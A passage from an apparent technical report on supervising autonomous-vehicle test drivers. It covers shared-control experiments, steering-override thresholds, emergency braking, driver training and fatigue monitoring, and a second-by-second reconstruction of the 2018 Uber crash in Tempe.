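A programme can also share control only briefly, during the change from automated to manual driving. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 32 drivers in a simulator. After a takeover request, drivers either received full control or shared the steering and pedals equally with the software (*α* fixed at 0.5). The car ahead braked hard one second after the request in the ordinary case and at the same moment as the request in the urgent case.

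The minimum time to collision was longer in both cases when drivers shared control with the car. Two other measures, which account for how long a car stays close to a collision, did not improve significantly. In the urgent case, results varied more between drivers when they shared control, and several crashed. But only one driver's minimum time to collision was more than 0.2 seconds worse with sharing than without, so the others who crashed had probably come very close to crashing without sharing too. That driver also reported a much higher workload. Drivers generally braked later when they shared control, perhaps because they expected the car to help.

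The software's half of the driving came from a recording of an experienced driver who had driven the route well. Participants therefore shared control with software that drove competently, even when a simulated sensor failure prompted the takeover. In a real prototype, the software may have caused the emergency, and sharing control equally could then leave half of its mistake in the combined command. The study supports sharing control when the software's driving is still sound, for example at a planned handover, but provides little evidence about silent failures.

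de Vries (2021), in *How simulators are solving the challenge of control handovers*, an article in a trade magazine, describes a similar experiment at Delft University of Technology. Thirty people travelled at 100 km/h in a simulated automated car and had to change lanes because a vehicle had stopped ahead. In one version the automation gave up the steering at once, and in the other it continued to guide the wheel with reduced force. With guidance, drivers swerved less and kept further back from the stopped vehicle, but passed it with less room at the side. They took just as long to respond. Guidance can therefore steady the manoeuvre after a takeover, but it didn't help people notice or decide faster.

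### Drivers who want to nudge the car

A driver may see the car drifting slightly and want to correct it without taking over. In *Take the Wheel*, Mok, Johns and colleagues (2016) tested whether people intervene more readily if they can do this. In their simulator, an automated car weaved within its lane four times, for 10 seconds each time. Ten adults could stop the weaving only by pressing a button that switched the automation off. Another ten could also grab the steering wheel and steer until they let go, when the automation resumed.

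Nine of the ten people with the extra option intervened at least once, compared with five of the ten without it. Some who did nothing said the car wasn't driving badly enough to justify switching the automation off. The researchers concluded that people tolerate imperfect driving more when their only remedy is to take over the driving.

A second experiment weakens this conclusion. Among teenagers, seven of ten intervened with the extra option and six of ten without it. Among people aged 60 to 77, three of ten intervened with the option and three of ten without it. Across all three age groups, 19 of 30 people intervened with the option and 14 of 30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

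Of the five adults who intervened when they had only the button, four grabbed the steering wheel first, although nobody had told them it would do anything. In the second experiment, one participant turned the wheel to almost 90 degrees and held it there, with no effect on the car. A test driver under pressure will probably also reach for the wheel, so steering and braking must both work as overrides even if the car also has a button.

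A test programme can get much of the benefit of nudging by making a full takeover almost as easy as a nudge. Grabbing the wheel should be enough to take over, and switching the software back on should take one simple action. The recording then shows clearly which stretches the software drove. If a programme allows nudges, it has to log each one.

### Confusion about who is driving

In Mok and colleagues' simulator, the instrument panel still showed that the automation was on after a driver had grabbed the wheel and was steering and working the pedals. A driver who trusted the display could have let go in a bend, thinking the car was steering, or expected it to brake by itself. Engineers call it *mode confusion* when a person acts as if a system were in a different mode from the one it is in.

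Shared control makes mode confusion more likely because the driver can control the steering while the software controls the speed, or the reverse. A driver who overrides the steering to avoid a parked car may assume the software has also released the accelerator. If it has not, the car may speed up as the driver steers through a narrow gap.

Sharing control can also blur a driver's sense of responsibility. One participant in the experiment by George and colleagues felt less responsible when the software could have completed a manoeuvre alone, or when the shared wheel seemed to force a movement. Another felt like a supervisor when control was traded and like a driver when it was shared. Test drivers have to feel responsible in every mode, which is harder when the design makes that feeling vary by mode.

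Most test cars are safest with only two modes, one in which the software does all the driving and one in which the person does. When the driver overrides the steering or brakes, the car then turns off both automated steering and automated speed control. It confirms the change with a distinctive sound, so the driver can keep watching the road. The driver has more to do immediately after an override than if the software kept one task, but always knows which tasks to do. If a programme needs a mode in which the driver and software share the driving, it should make that mode feel and sound different, and should use the same rules in every car its drivers may be assigned.

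UN Regulation 171 sets comparable requirements for driver assistance in production cars. Manufacturers must help the driver stay aware of which mode the system is in and prevent it from switching rapidly between active and standby. Both requirements also suit prototypes with test drivers, which the regulation doesn't cover.

### Setting the override threshold

If pushing the wheel switches the software off, designers must choose how hard the driver has to push. George and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2 N m, which corresponds to about 1 newton at the rim of a 19-centimetre-radius wheel, or the weight of a small apple. Such a sensitive setting can work in a simulator, but on the road a resting hand or a pothole could apply more torque than that. The software would then stop steering when the driver did not intend to take over, and if the driver didn't notice, nobody would be steering the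 car.

If the override threshold is too high, the software keeps pulling against the driver's attempts to correct the car, and some drivers will conclude that the override has failed.

Mok and colleagues prevented accidental overrides with a filter that ignored any touch shorter than half a second. In an emergency, the filter would also delay deliberate overrides. A sudden steering fault leaves the driver only 0.95 seconds, as calculated earlier, and the filter alone would use more than half of that.

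A designer can avoid most of this delay with two torque thresholds. For example, a firm push of 3 N m could end automated steering immediately, while a light push of 1 N m would do so only if it lasted half a second. Braking can take effect immediately, because drivers rarely press the pedal by accident and the resulting slowdown is usually less dangerous than a missed override. To choose the actual steering thresholds, the programme should record the torque that its drivers apply when they rest their hands on the wheel during ordinary shifts, set both thresholds above it, and check on a closed track that every driver can exceed them without strain.

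### Handing the wheel back smoothly

An override can also make the driver turn the wheel too far if the motor suddenly stops resisting. A driver holding the wheel against 4 N m of guidance is still pushing with 4 N m when the guidance stops, so the wheel turns further than intended before the driver's arms can relax. Participants in the experiment by George and colleagues complained of such overshoots and of the effort of readjusting after abrupt takeovers.

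The motor can fade its torque over two or three tenths of a second instead. A longer fade would feel smoother, but the faulty steering would also last longer. A torque cap reduces the problem because the driver never has to push very hard.

Returning control to the software needs more care. In *Take the Wheel*, the automation resumed the instant the driver let go and made sharp corrections to return to its own path. The researchers think this is why participants rated the car as less safe when they could nudge it. George and colleagues' version waited until the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than one second, then gradually took over again.

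Neither method suits a test car after a silent failure. If the driver steers around a motorcyclist whom the software has not detected and then relaxes, the software will still steer back towards the motorcyclist, though more smoothly. The software should therefore stay off until the driver deliberately switches it on again. It should also plan a new path from the car's current position, and stay off if the car is turning sharply or is far from that path.

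### Reliance on guidance and shifting authority

People adapt to steering guidance and can steer worse when it stops. In a 2015 simulator experiment, Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter had 32 people drive with several kinds of haptic guidance and switched it off without warning near the end of each drive. Some versions guided the wheel all the time, and others only when the car was more than half a metre from the centre of the lane. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre, but people steered less well for a short time after it stopped. The versions that acted only beyond half a metre had no such after-effect and also prevented large errors.

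If a test car has guidance at all, this favours the kind that stays off while the driver is steering acceptably. The driver then keeps practising ordinary steering and is less likely to mistake the motor's steering for their own. A programme that prefers continuous guidance should switch it off regularly on a closed track, so that drivers know how the car feels without it.

Some designs change the driver's authority as conditions change, for instance by giving the driver more near junctions and the software more on an empty motorway. In a blended system, if *α* falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while the software steers straight ahead, turning the wheel 10 degrees produces 4 degrees of steering instead of 8. This has the same effect as changing the steering ratio, which made even forewarned drivers steer badly in the Stanford experiment.

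A designer can limit the harm by letting the driver's authority rise at once whenever the driver pushes, but fall only slowly, on a straight road, and after a signal that the driver has acknowledged. A margin between the conditions for raising and lowering authority keeps the system from switching back and forth when the car is near the boundary. The programme should also record the driver's authority at every moment, or nobody will be able to tell afterwards whose steering the car followed.

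A test programme gains little from changing how the driver and software share control mid-drive. The company can set the driver's share before the drive, when the driver has time to learn it.

### Overrides that do not depend on the software under test

All the thresholds and torque limits above fail if the software has to apply them. Suppose the computer that plans the car's path also reads the steering-torque sensor and decides when the driver has taken over. If that computer freezes while commanding a left turn, the same fault that keeps the car turning also stops the computer from detecting that the driver is pushing the wheel to the right.

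If the software failed dangerously once every 1,000 miles, and the same fault blocked the override in one of every 100 failures, then about once every 100,000 miles the programme would have a failure that no driver could correct, however well trained. If the override instead had a separate path that failed for unrelated reasons, once in 100,000 attempts, this would happen about once every 100 million miles.

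The brake override is the easier one to separate from the software. The pedal should keep its ordinary connection to the brakes, so that pressing it slows the car even if every computer added for the test has stopped working. A switch on the pedal should also directly cut off the software's accelerator command, because otherwise the engine or motor may push against the brakes.

For steering, a small separate controller can sit between the software and the steering motor. It reads the driver's torque from its own sensor and limits the motor's torque and how quickly that torque changes. It disconnects the software when the driver's torque exceeds the threshold or when the software stops sending a regular signal that it is running. If the controller fails, the motor should lose power so that the driver can still steer with the wheel. UNECE describes a kind of power-assisted steering in which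 the driver can steer by muscular effort alone when the assistance has a fault. A car that steers only by wire doesn't allow this, so it needs a second electronic path.

The rate limit should be stricter than in production cars. Regulation 171 allows assistance systems to increase sideways acceleration by up to 5 m/s² each second, to a maximum of 3 m/s². A car that began to swerve at those limits would cross the 0.9-metre margin in about 1.05 seconds, compared with 1.75 seconds under the limit of 1 m/s² each second in the earlier table.

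The programme should deliberately cause faults to test whether the driver's controls work independently of the software. On a closed track, engineers can freeze the software while it is steering, make it command full torque, or disconnect its power, and check each time that the driver can still steer and brake. They should repeat these checks after any change to the wiring or the controller, and drivers should test the steering and braking overrides at the start of every shift.

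### When automatic emergency braking should stay on

An override can't help when the driver has too little time to use it. In some of those cases, an *automatic emergency braking* system, which detects an imminent collision and brakes automatically, can act instead. Regulation 171 requires production cars with driver assistance to have such a system and forbids the driver assistance from switching it off or suppressing its braking. Companies testing prototypes have sometimes disabled it, as Uber did in the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

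A company testing an autonomous vehicle has reasons to turn off the car's separate emergency braking system. Two systems that command the brakes may interfere with each other, and a false alarm can cause a hard stop in front of following traffic. Emergency braking may also hide a fault by stopping the car before the company learns whether its own software would have done so.

A late trigger answers most of the last objection. The emergency system can rearrange the earlier stopping-distance formula to find the braking it needs at speed *v* and distance *d* from the obstacle:

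required braking = *v*² ÷ (2*d*)

In the earlier case, a car travels at 25 mph towards a stationary lorry, and its software normally brakes at 3 m/s². During a normal stop, the required braking stays at about 3 m/s². If the software does nothing, the required braking rises as the car gets closer, reaching 6 m/s² at 0.93 seconds from impact. An emergency system set to act at 6 m/s² therefore doesn't interfere with the software's normal braking, and it gives the company almost a full second to see that the software has failed. Brakes that can reach 7 m/s² can still stop the car if they respond within about 0.13 seconds.

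That second is also the driver's first chance to act. In the earlier calculation, 62% of drivers who waited for the software at this speed braked too late. The emergency system would catch many of those cases, but the company should count each activation as a failure of both the software and the driver, even if the car stopped with room to spare. Otherwise, the emergency system will make the programme look safer than its other safeguards justify.

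Interference is easier to avoid with brakes than with steering, because a separate controller can apply the hardest braking that the driver, the software or the emergency system requests, without averaging the commands. Emergency steering has no equivalent rule, since swerving harder is not safer if the direction is wrong. Regulation 79 therefore restricts how emergency steering may move the car, for example by at most 0.75 metres sideways on a road without lane markings. Regulation 171 also allows assistance systems to suppress emergency steering in some circumstances, but not emergency braking.

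The emergency system should have its own sensors and computer as far as possible. If it relies on the test software's list of detected objects, it will miss any pedestrian the software misses. A factory-fitted system is a good starting point, but the company has to check how it behaves in the modified car. The system may mistake a strong accelerator or steering command from the software for the driver taking control, and cancel its braking.

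On public roads, emergency braking should therefore stay on unless the company has shown on a closed track that it makes that particular car more dangerous. In that case, the company should repair or replace the braking system before the car returns to traffic. To test whether the software would stop without help, engineers can switch emergency braking off on the track and use an inflatable target in place of the lorry.

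## Selecting, training and monitoring test drivers

Even a well-designed override fails if the driver does not notice the problem or hesitates to act. Companies try to prevent this through how they choose, train, schedule and monitor test drivers.

The most detailed public guidance remains the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's 2019 document. Connected Automated Driving, a European information site, still listed the document's first edition in August 2026. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), known as J3018, incorporated the consortium's material, and this edition was still active in June 2026. SAE's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) has since added a skill endorsement for individual test drivers. The British counterpart is the *Safety operators in automated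 vehicle testing and trialling guide*, from BSI, the national standards body.

The consortium's members agreed on its criteria, but it cites almost no evidence that the criteria prevent crashes. Most of the evidence for them comes from experiments on people who were not test drivers.

### Selection and training, in order

Selection should keep out people who drive badly or take risks. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium asks for at least three years' driving experience, no serious traffic violation in the past three years, a driving assessment, a drug test and a criminal background check. A clean record is some evidence of how well a person drives, but little evidence of how long they can stay attentive. Interviewers should also look for people who are interested in the technology but expect it to fail. The link between trust and crashes in the Volvo experiments supports this to some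 extent, but a candidate's scepticism may fade after a month of smooth driving. Companies could test candidates more directly by having them supervise a car on a closed track for an hour or more and counting the faults they miss.

Trainees then practise manual driving, because a driver who intervenes in time can still steer badly. They learn stopping distances, evasive manoeuvres and how to keep control of the car afterwards, first on a closed course and then in the kind of traffic where the software will drive. They must pass a written and a practical exam before they start training with the software. The Stanford steering experiment suggests practising at the speeds of the later tests, since people adjusted to changed steering only by driving with it.

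Next, trainees learn the software's limits, to counter over-trust and mode confusion. They learn what each sensor detects well or badly, what the software cannot handle and how to tell whether it is on. Classroom teaching is not enough, as the crashes after Volvo's half-hour class showed.

The consortium therefore follows classroom teaching with training on a closed course. Trainees first watch the software handle scripted situations whose outcome the instructors know. The instructors then use *fault injection*, deliberately making the car misbehave or putting it in situations beyond its abilities. For example, Argo AI's president told Axios that someone with a computer in the car could make the steering wheel turn hard left.

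Fault injection lets drivers practise responding to silent failures, but practice with one fault may not prepare them for another. At Volvo, some participants who had experienced a lane drift still hit an obstacle later in the same drive. Instructors should therefore vary the faults, run some sessions without any, and introduce some faults only after an hour of uneventful driving. The consortium rules out fault injection on public roads and accepts simulators for faults that could injure someone, although simulators do not reproduce the feel of the car.

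On public roads, trainees may start as observers or co-drivers, and experienced staff check their skills as the traffic gets harder. SAE International also recommends pairing novices with experienced testers. Pairing protects the public from some beginners' mistakes, but an experienced passenger can correct a bad habit more easily than help in a sudden emergency. According to Axios, training in 2018 typically took at least a month.

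A driver's knowledge goes out of date whenever the software changes. At least once a day, the crew should hear what has changed since their last drive, what the software still does badly, and what to expect from the route and the weather. The checks start again whenever the crew, vehicle or trip changes. After the trip, the crew reports every unplanned intervention, and the engineers add newly found limitations to the next briefing. The consortium gives no data on how well these briefings work.

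In retraining, drivers return to the closed course to practise handling faults and making evasive manoeuvres, which they rarely need to do on the road. Drivers also need retraining after a long absence or when their skills have slipped. The consortium sets no interval for refresher courses. A programme can set its own interval by testing drivers when they return for a refresher, and shorten it if they have become slower or less precise.

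### One person or two

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends at least two people in the car during early testing. Usually, the driver watches the road while a co-driver monitors the software on a laptop and takes notes, so the driver has no reason to look at a screen. The co-driver can warn that the software has not detected a pedestrian, or notice that the driver is holding a phone. The two can also swap seats so that neither has to watch the road for as long at a stretch.

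A co-driver is less useful in an emergency. They have to see the danger and speak, and the driver then has to understand the warning and act. In the earlier example of a car approaching a stationary lorry at 45 mph, the driver had 1.9 seconds in total. Unless the car has a second brake pedal, a co-driver can therefore do more about a driver who is getting sleepy than about a sudden failure.

Waymo found that sleepiness was hard for a co-driver to notice. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022), by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, explains that the co-driver faces forward and can't see the driver's face clearly. Co-drivers may also be busy with other tasks, and can become tired themselves. Drivers took pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague, and co-drivers were reluctant to report someone they felt close to. People also timed their extra breaks to suit their colleague,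 and some assumed they were fine until their colleague said otherwise.

A second person in the car roughly doubles the wage bill for each hour of testing, though their notes may save work later. A lone driver who takes a 15-minute break after every two hours still keeps the car running 89% of the time, so avoiding breaks is a weak reason on its own to pay for two people. Better reasons are that two people can check each other and take shorter turns monitoring the car.

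The consortium's advice to use two people early on suits the workload, because immature software needs more notes and interventions. It does less to address boredom, since drivers have less to do as the software improves. Training poses a similar difficulty. According to Gardnerweb's *SAE updates standards for AV test drivers*, the 2019 edition of J3018 distinguished the skills needed for early prototypes from those needed for more advanced ones. Favaro and colleagues warn against taking such distinctions to mean that fatigue is less of a concern in late prototypes, because their drivers have less to do.

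A programme should therefore use pairs for new drivers, new kinds of road and major software changes, and keep using them until it has shown that its lone drivers catch injected faults late in a shift as reliably as pairs do. A company that removes the second person, as Uber did before the Tempe crash, has to replace the checking that person did as well as the note-taking.

### What driver monitoring can and cannot detect

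A driver-monitoring camera usually films the face in infrared light, so it works at night too. Software estimates where the head or eyes are pointing and how long the eyelids stay closed, and sounds an alert when one of these measures passes a limit. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends some form of monitoring for all test drivers. If the monitoring system gives no real-time alerts, someone should review the recordings periodically.

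How much attention a driver needs to pay depends on the traffic. Cabrall argues that a monitor should compare the driver's attention with the demands of the scene, because people learn to ignore a system that alerts them needlessly. A two-second limit on looking away may be too strict on an empty road and too lenient at a crossing.

In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023) tried such a comparison in Sydney. Seven people took turns as safety driver over 25 laps. At a busy junction, a computer compared the direction of the driver's head with the positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Vehicles and pedestrians close to that direction counted fully, and those slightly further out counted half. An algorithm that groups similar cases then labelled 10 laps as low attention and 15 as regular.

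These labels show that some laps differed from others, but they do not measure how likely a driver would be to miss a hazard. The method also ignores drowsiness and cannot follow eye movements. A more serious weakness for a test car is that the method checks only whether the driver faced objects that the car's own sensors and software had detected. If the software misses a pedestrian, the monitor cannot detect that the driver missed the pedestrian too.

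Cameras cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is also thinking about it. In the Volvo experiments, reminders reduced long glances away from the road but did not prevent the crashes. A test programme should therefore not count monitoring as protection against over-trust or mind-wandering.

Drowsiness is also uncommon, so even a fairly accurate detector can give mostly false alerts. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver is drowsy in 20 of 1,000 ten-minute periods. A camera that detects 90% of drowsy periods and wrongly flags 5% of the others gives 18 correct alerts and 49 false ones, so only 27% of its alerts are right. If a person then checks each alert on video with the same error rates, 87% of the confirmed alerts are right, but the two steps together miss nearly four of the 20 drowsy periods, compared with two for the camera alone. The actual gain would be smaller,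 because the camera and the person rely on the same view of the driver's face and may make the same mistakes.

The system should therefore alert the driver at once, and the person doing the human check should decide only what happens next. A driver who looked away briefly can carry on, but one whose eyes are closing needs to stop supervising, because an alarm wakes them briefly but doesn't relieve their fatigue.

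### Waymo's fatigue framework

Waymo's framework grew partly out of the trial in which Google lent automated cars to its employees. Favaro and colleagues add to the company's earlier account, reporting that drivers behaved incautiously in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes and 11% of those under 15 minutes. Some fell asleep. The extra time to misbehave in long sessions is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the short sessions averaged ten minutes and the risk per minute stayed constant, a session would have to last about an hour and a half to reach a 66% chance of incautious behavior.

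The framework has 20 countermeasures, which serve three purposes:

- **Prevention** includes teaching drivers about sleep and planning shifts around it. When start times have to change, they should move later from day to day, because people find it harder to adjust to earlier ones.
- **Monitoring** combines the driver's own judgement with a camera and remote observers. Drivers rate their sleepiness on a nine-point scale, and at 6 ("some signs of sleepiness") they should consider a break and then rate themselves again. The observers use five levels of drowsiness. Closing the eyes for two seconds or longer is a sign of the fourth level, and for more than four seconds a sign of the fifth.
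- **Mitigation** includes extra breaks, a move to work off the road and, in serious cases, sending someone to collect the driver and the car.

Supervisors should not use drivers' sleepiness ratings to judge their performance, since drivers would then have a reason to claim they were alert. To reduce bias, several observers rate each flagged video independently, without knowing that the camera or a colleague has flagged it.

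The framework also gives drivers a task when they have had little interaction with the car for a while. The system may ask a question about the traffic, which the driver answers by pressing a button on the wheel. Drivers can ignore any question when safety requires it. If they miss one, the system asks another, and a second miss leads to an alert, a call or a break. Favaro and colleagues cite research in which such tasks improved drivers' performance, but only briefly. A correct answer shows only that the driver was awake enough to answer, and the question may distract them at a bad moment.

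Another alert deals with accidental takeovers. If a driver knocks the accelerator after hitting a pothole and switches off the software without noticing, the car repeats the warning and may contact support staff.

The framework is more thorough than the consortium's guidance, especially on how to respond to a tired driver. But it mainly addresses fatigue that drivers do not choose, and leaves deliberate phone use and over-trust largely to other measures. The paper gives no before-and-after figures for missed failures, and says researchers still need to validate many of the methods for this kind of work. According to Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022), Favaro herself said monitoring technology alone was not the solution.

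Later reports describe injuries to test drivers, a risk that none of these measures addresses. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes injury records examined by TechCrunch. Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from hard braking. One driver was unable to work for more than 150 days. Zoox said its injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its fleet had driven. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports at least 24 injuries to test drivers in 2024 and 2025, including one to a hand caught by the moving steering wheel. Programmes that want drivers to keep their hands on the wheel should therefore teach a light grip that lets the rim turn freely, and limit how fast the software can turn it.

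### When the driver should step in

When a test driver takes over early, the company learns less about how the vehicle would have handled the situation, but waiting leaves the driver less time to act. Without a written rule, each driver has to decide alone when to take over, often in less than a second.

A test driver may not have time to wait and see whether the software will brake. In the example of the stationary lorry at 45 mph, hard braking has to begin 1.44 seconds before impact. With the same assumed spread of intervention times, 99% of interventions take no more than about 3.0 seconds. To brake in time in 99% of cases, the driver must therefore begin to respond about 4.5 seconds before impact, 90 metres from the lorry. Software that brakes at 3 m/s² does not normally start until 3.35 seconds before impact, so by the time its failure to brake becomes visible, the driver is already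 more than a second late by this standard. If the software braked at 2 m/s², it would start 5.0 seconds before impact, and the driver could wait about half a second to see whether it had braked.

A test programme can calculate in advance how long its drivers can safely wait before intervening. Since drivers cannot do this calculation on the road, they can instead learn reference points, such as the distance from a queue of traffic at which they should brake if the car is not already braking.

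Test drivers should take over at the first doubt when someone could get hurt. They may let the software continue when the worst likely result is a missed turn, a clumsy path through an empty junction or a long hesitation with nobody behind. Drivers then decide based on what could happen if the software is wrong, which they can judge more easily than how likely it is to be wrong. Taking over early also lets them brake gently, which lowers the risk of being hit from behind.

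After a test driver takes over, the company can still investigate what the software would have done. It has a recording of what the software detected and planned up to the takeover. It can also recreate the scene on a closed course with an inflatable target and let the software continue. This won't reproduce everything, particularly how other road users would have reacted, but it doesn't put anyone in traffic at risk.

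The rule works only if supervisors support it. A company that ranks drivers by miles without a takeover rewards them for waiting to take over. It should instead review whether each intervention came early enough. If a contractor employs the drivers, as Transdev does for Waymo, its supervisors have to follow the same policy.

### An illustrative shift

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium suggests a baseline of a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for the traffic, the software and how rested the driver is. It also calls for a written limit on daily hours, based on rules for other transport workers, such as the 11 hours of driving allowed for truck drivers. The consortium acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for test drivers. In laboratory studies, most of the decline in attention occurred within 20 to 35 minutes, so two hours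 makes more sense as an upper limit than as a target.

The following plan is an invented example for two qualified drivers, A and B, who test moderately mature software on city streets in daytime.

| Start | In the driver's seat | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 07:30 | | Sleepiness ratings, briefing, vehicle checks and override test |
| 08:00 | A | Manual drive to the test area |
| 08:15 | A | Supervises for 45 minutes |
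| 09:00 | | Stop and swap seats |
| 09:05 | B | Supervises for 45 minutes |
| 09:50 | | 20-minute break outside the car, new ratings |
| 10:10 | A | Supervises for 45 minutes |
| 10:55 | | Stop and swap seats |
| 11:00 | B | Supervises for 45 minutes |
| 11:45 | | 45-minute meal break, new ratings |
| 12:30 | A | Supervises for 45 minutes |
| 13:15 | | Stop and swap seats |
| 13:20 | B | Supervises for 45 minutes |
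| 14:05 | B | Manual drive back |
| 14:20 | | Debriefing and reports until 15:00 |

The car drives itself for four and a half hours, and each person supervises for two and a quarter hours. Swapping every 30 minutes would match the laboratory results better but require more stops. The person in the other seat is still working, on a different task, so both people also take the breaks.

The alert thresholds are also illustrative, except for the sleepiness rating of 6 and the two-second eye closure, which come from Waymo's framework. The plan's responses to both are stricter than the framework's.

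| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Eyes away from the road and mirrors for 2 seconds | Tone and seat vibration |
| Three such alerts in 15 minutes | Stop at the next safe place and swap seats |
| Two missed questions in a row | Stop for a 15-minute break |
| Sleepiness rating of 6 or more | 15-minute break and a new rating; if it is still 6 or more, no more driving that day |
| Eyes closed for 2 seconds | Loud alarm, stop at the nearest safe place, no more driving that day |
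| Monitoring camera fails | Drive manually until it works again |

Testing ends for the day after any collision, or after a dangerous failure that the driver missed or corrected too late. It also ends if either person can no longer drive, because the other would have to supervise for twice as long without relief. The remaining driver then drives the car back manually, or waits for a colleague if they are tired too.

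## Crashes that happened with a test driver on board

In March 2018, an Uber test car with a test driver on board killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber already had several of the usual safeguards. Its test drivers completed a three-week course, a camera in the car filmed them, and company policy banned phones at the wheel. This crash has the fullest public record of any with a test driver on board. Other cases have thinner records but show different ways supervision can fail.

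### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was supervising a modified Volvo XC90 on an 11-mile test loop. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the software driving. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

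The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The times below come from its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

| Seconds before impact | What the software registered or did | What the test driver did |
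|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drove at 44 mph, with Herzberg not yet detected | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg; classified as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane to the left | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
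| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around; began a one-second delay | Looking down |
| About 1 | Delay continued | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Delay ended; sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
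| 0.02 | Switched off when the driver steered | Steered left, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It based its predictions on an object's class and previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed, so each time it reclassified Herzberg, it had no record of her earlier movement. Uber had also not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although its test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing so.

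The system did not alert the driver to the failure until the last fifth of a second before the crash, too late for anyone to respond.

### A delay that relied on the test driver

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car would have to brake harder than 7 m/s², or increase its braking by more than 5 m/s² each second, to avoid a collision. When the software detected one, it delayed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The driver could take over during that second, but the car did not signal that the delay had begun. The NTSB's earlier *Vehicle Automation Report* described the driver as the "primary countermeasure" in such situations.

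After the delay, the software braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these rules increased the impact speed. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. Removing only the delay would have cut it to 30 to 35 mph, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised the limit on braking build-up from 5 to 20 m/s² per second, and let the software brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact.

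The car's factory-fitted emergency braking could have acted independently, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the test software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favoured Volvo's system. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

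Over nine months, Uber solved the problem that had led it to test without emergency braking. It changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on whose system would take precedence, and the two systems ran together when testing resumed in December 2018.

### What an attentive driver could have done

Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to Billeaud and Snow's Associated Press report, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. But the camera in the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the first loop, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

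The test driver told investigators she had been using the tablet through which drivers reported events to Uber. The tablet's data showed no such activity, and a video service's records showed that her phone had streamed a television programme throughout the trip.

Darkness does not explain the crash either. Four nights later, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague in similar clothing and saw her from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so a driver on an ordinary trip would need to be closer to see a pedestrian. But Herzberg was only about 350 feet away when the radar detected her, nothing blocked the view, and the NTSB found the street lighting sufficient.

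The NTSB said even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg at first, because the car was still coming out of a bend, which it left 3.9 seconds before impact. It calculated that a driver who braked as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend could have stopped in time. Counting from the first radar detection, the driver had 3.5 seconds to begin braking. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

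The stopping-distance formula used earlier suggests that the lower figure of 1.9 seconds is cautious. At 44 mph, with the 0.92 g of braking that police measured on that road, a car must start braking about 1.1 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian, so the driver has 2.8 seconds after the end of the bend to react. Under the illustrative intervention times from the stationary lorry example, about 12% of attentive drivers would brake too late to stop if they had 1.9 seconds, and about 2% if they had 2.8. Many of those drivers would still hit her at a lower speed or slow down enough for her to get out of the way.

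### One driver, and video that nobody watched

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, Uber put a driver and a co-driver in each test car. That autumn the company introduced the tablet, removed the co-driver, gave the note-taking to the driver and used the freed staff to run more cars. The NTSB found that the change added to the driver's work and removed someone who could have noticed the hazard or reminded the driver of her duties.

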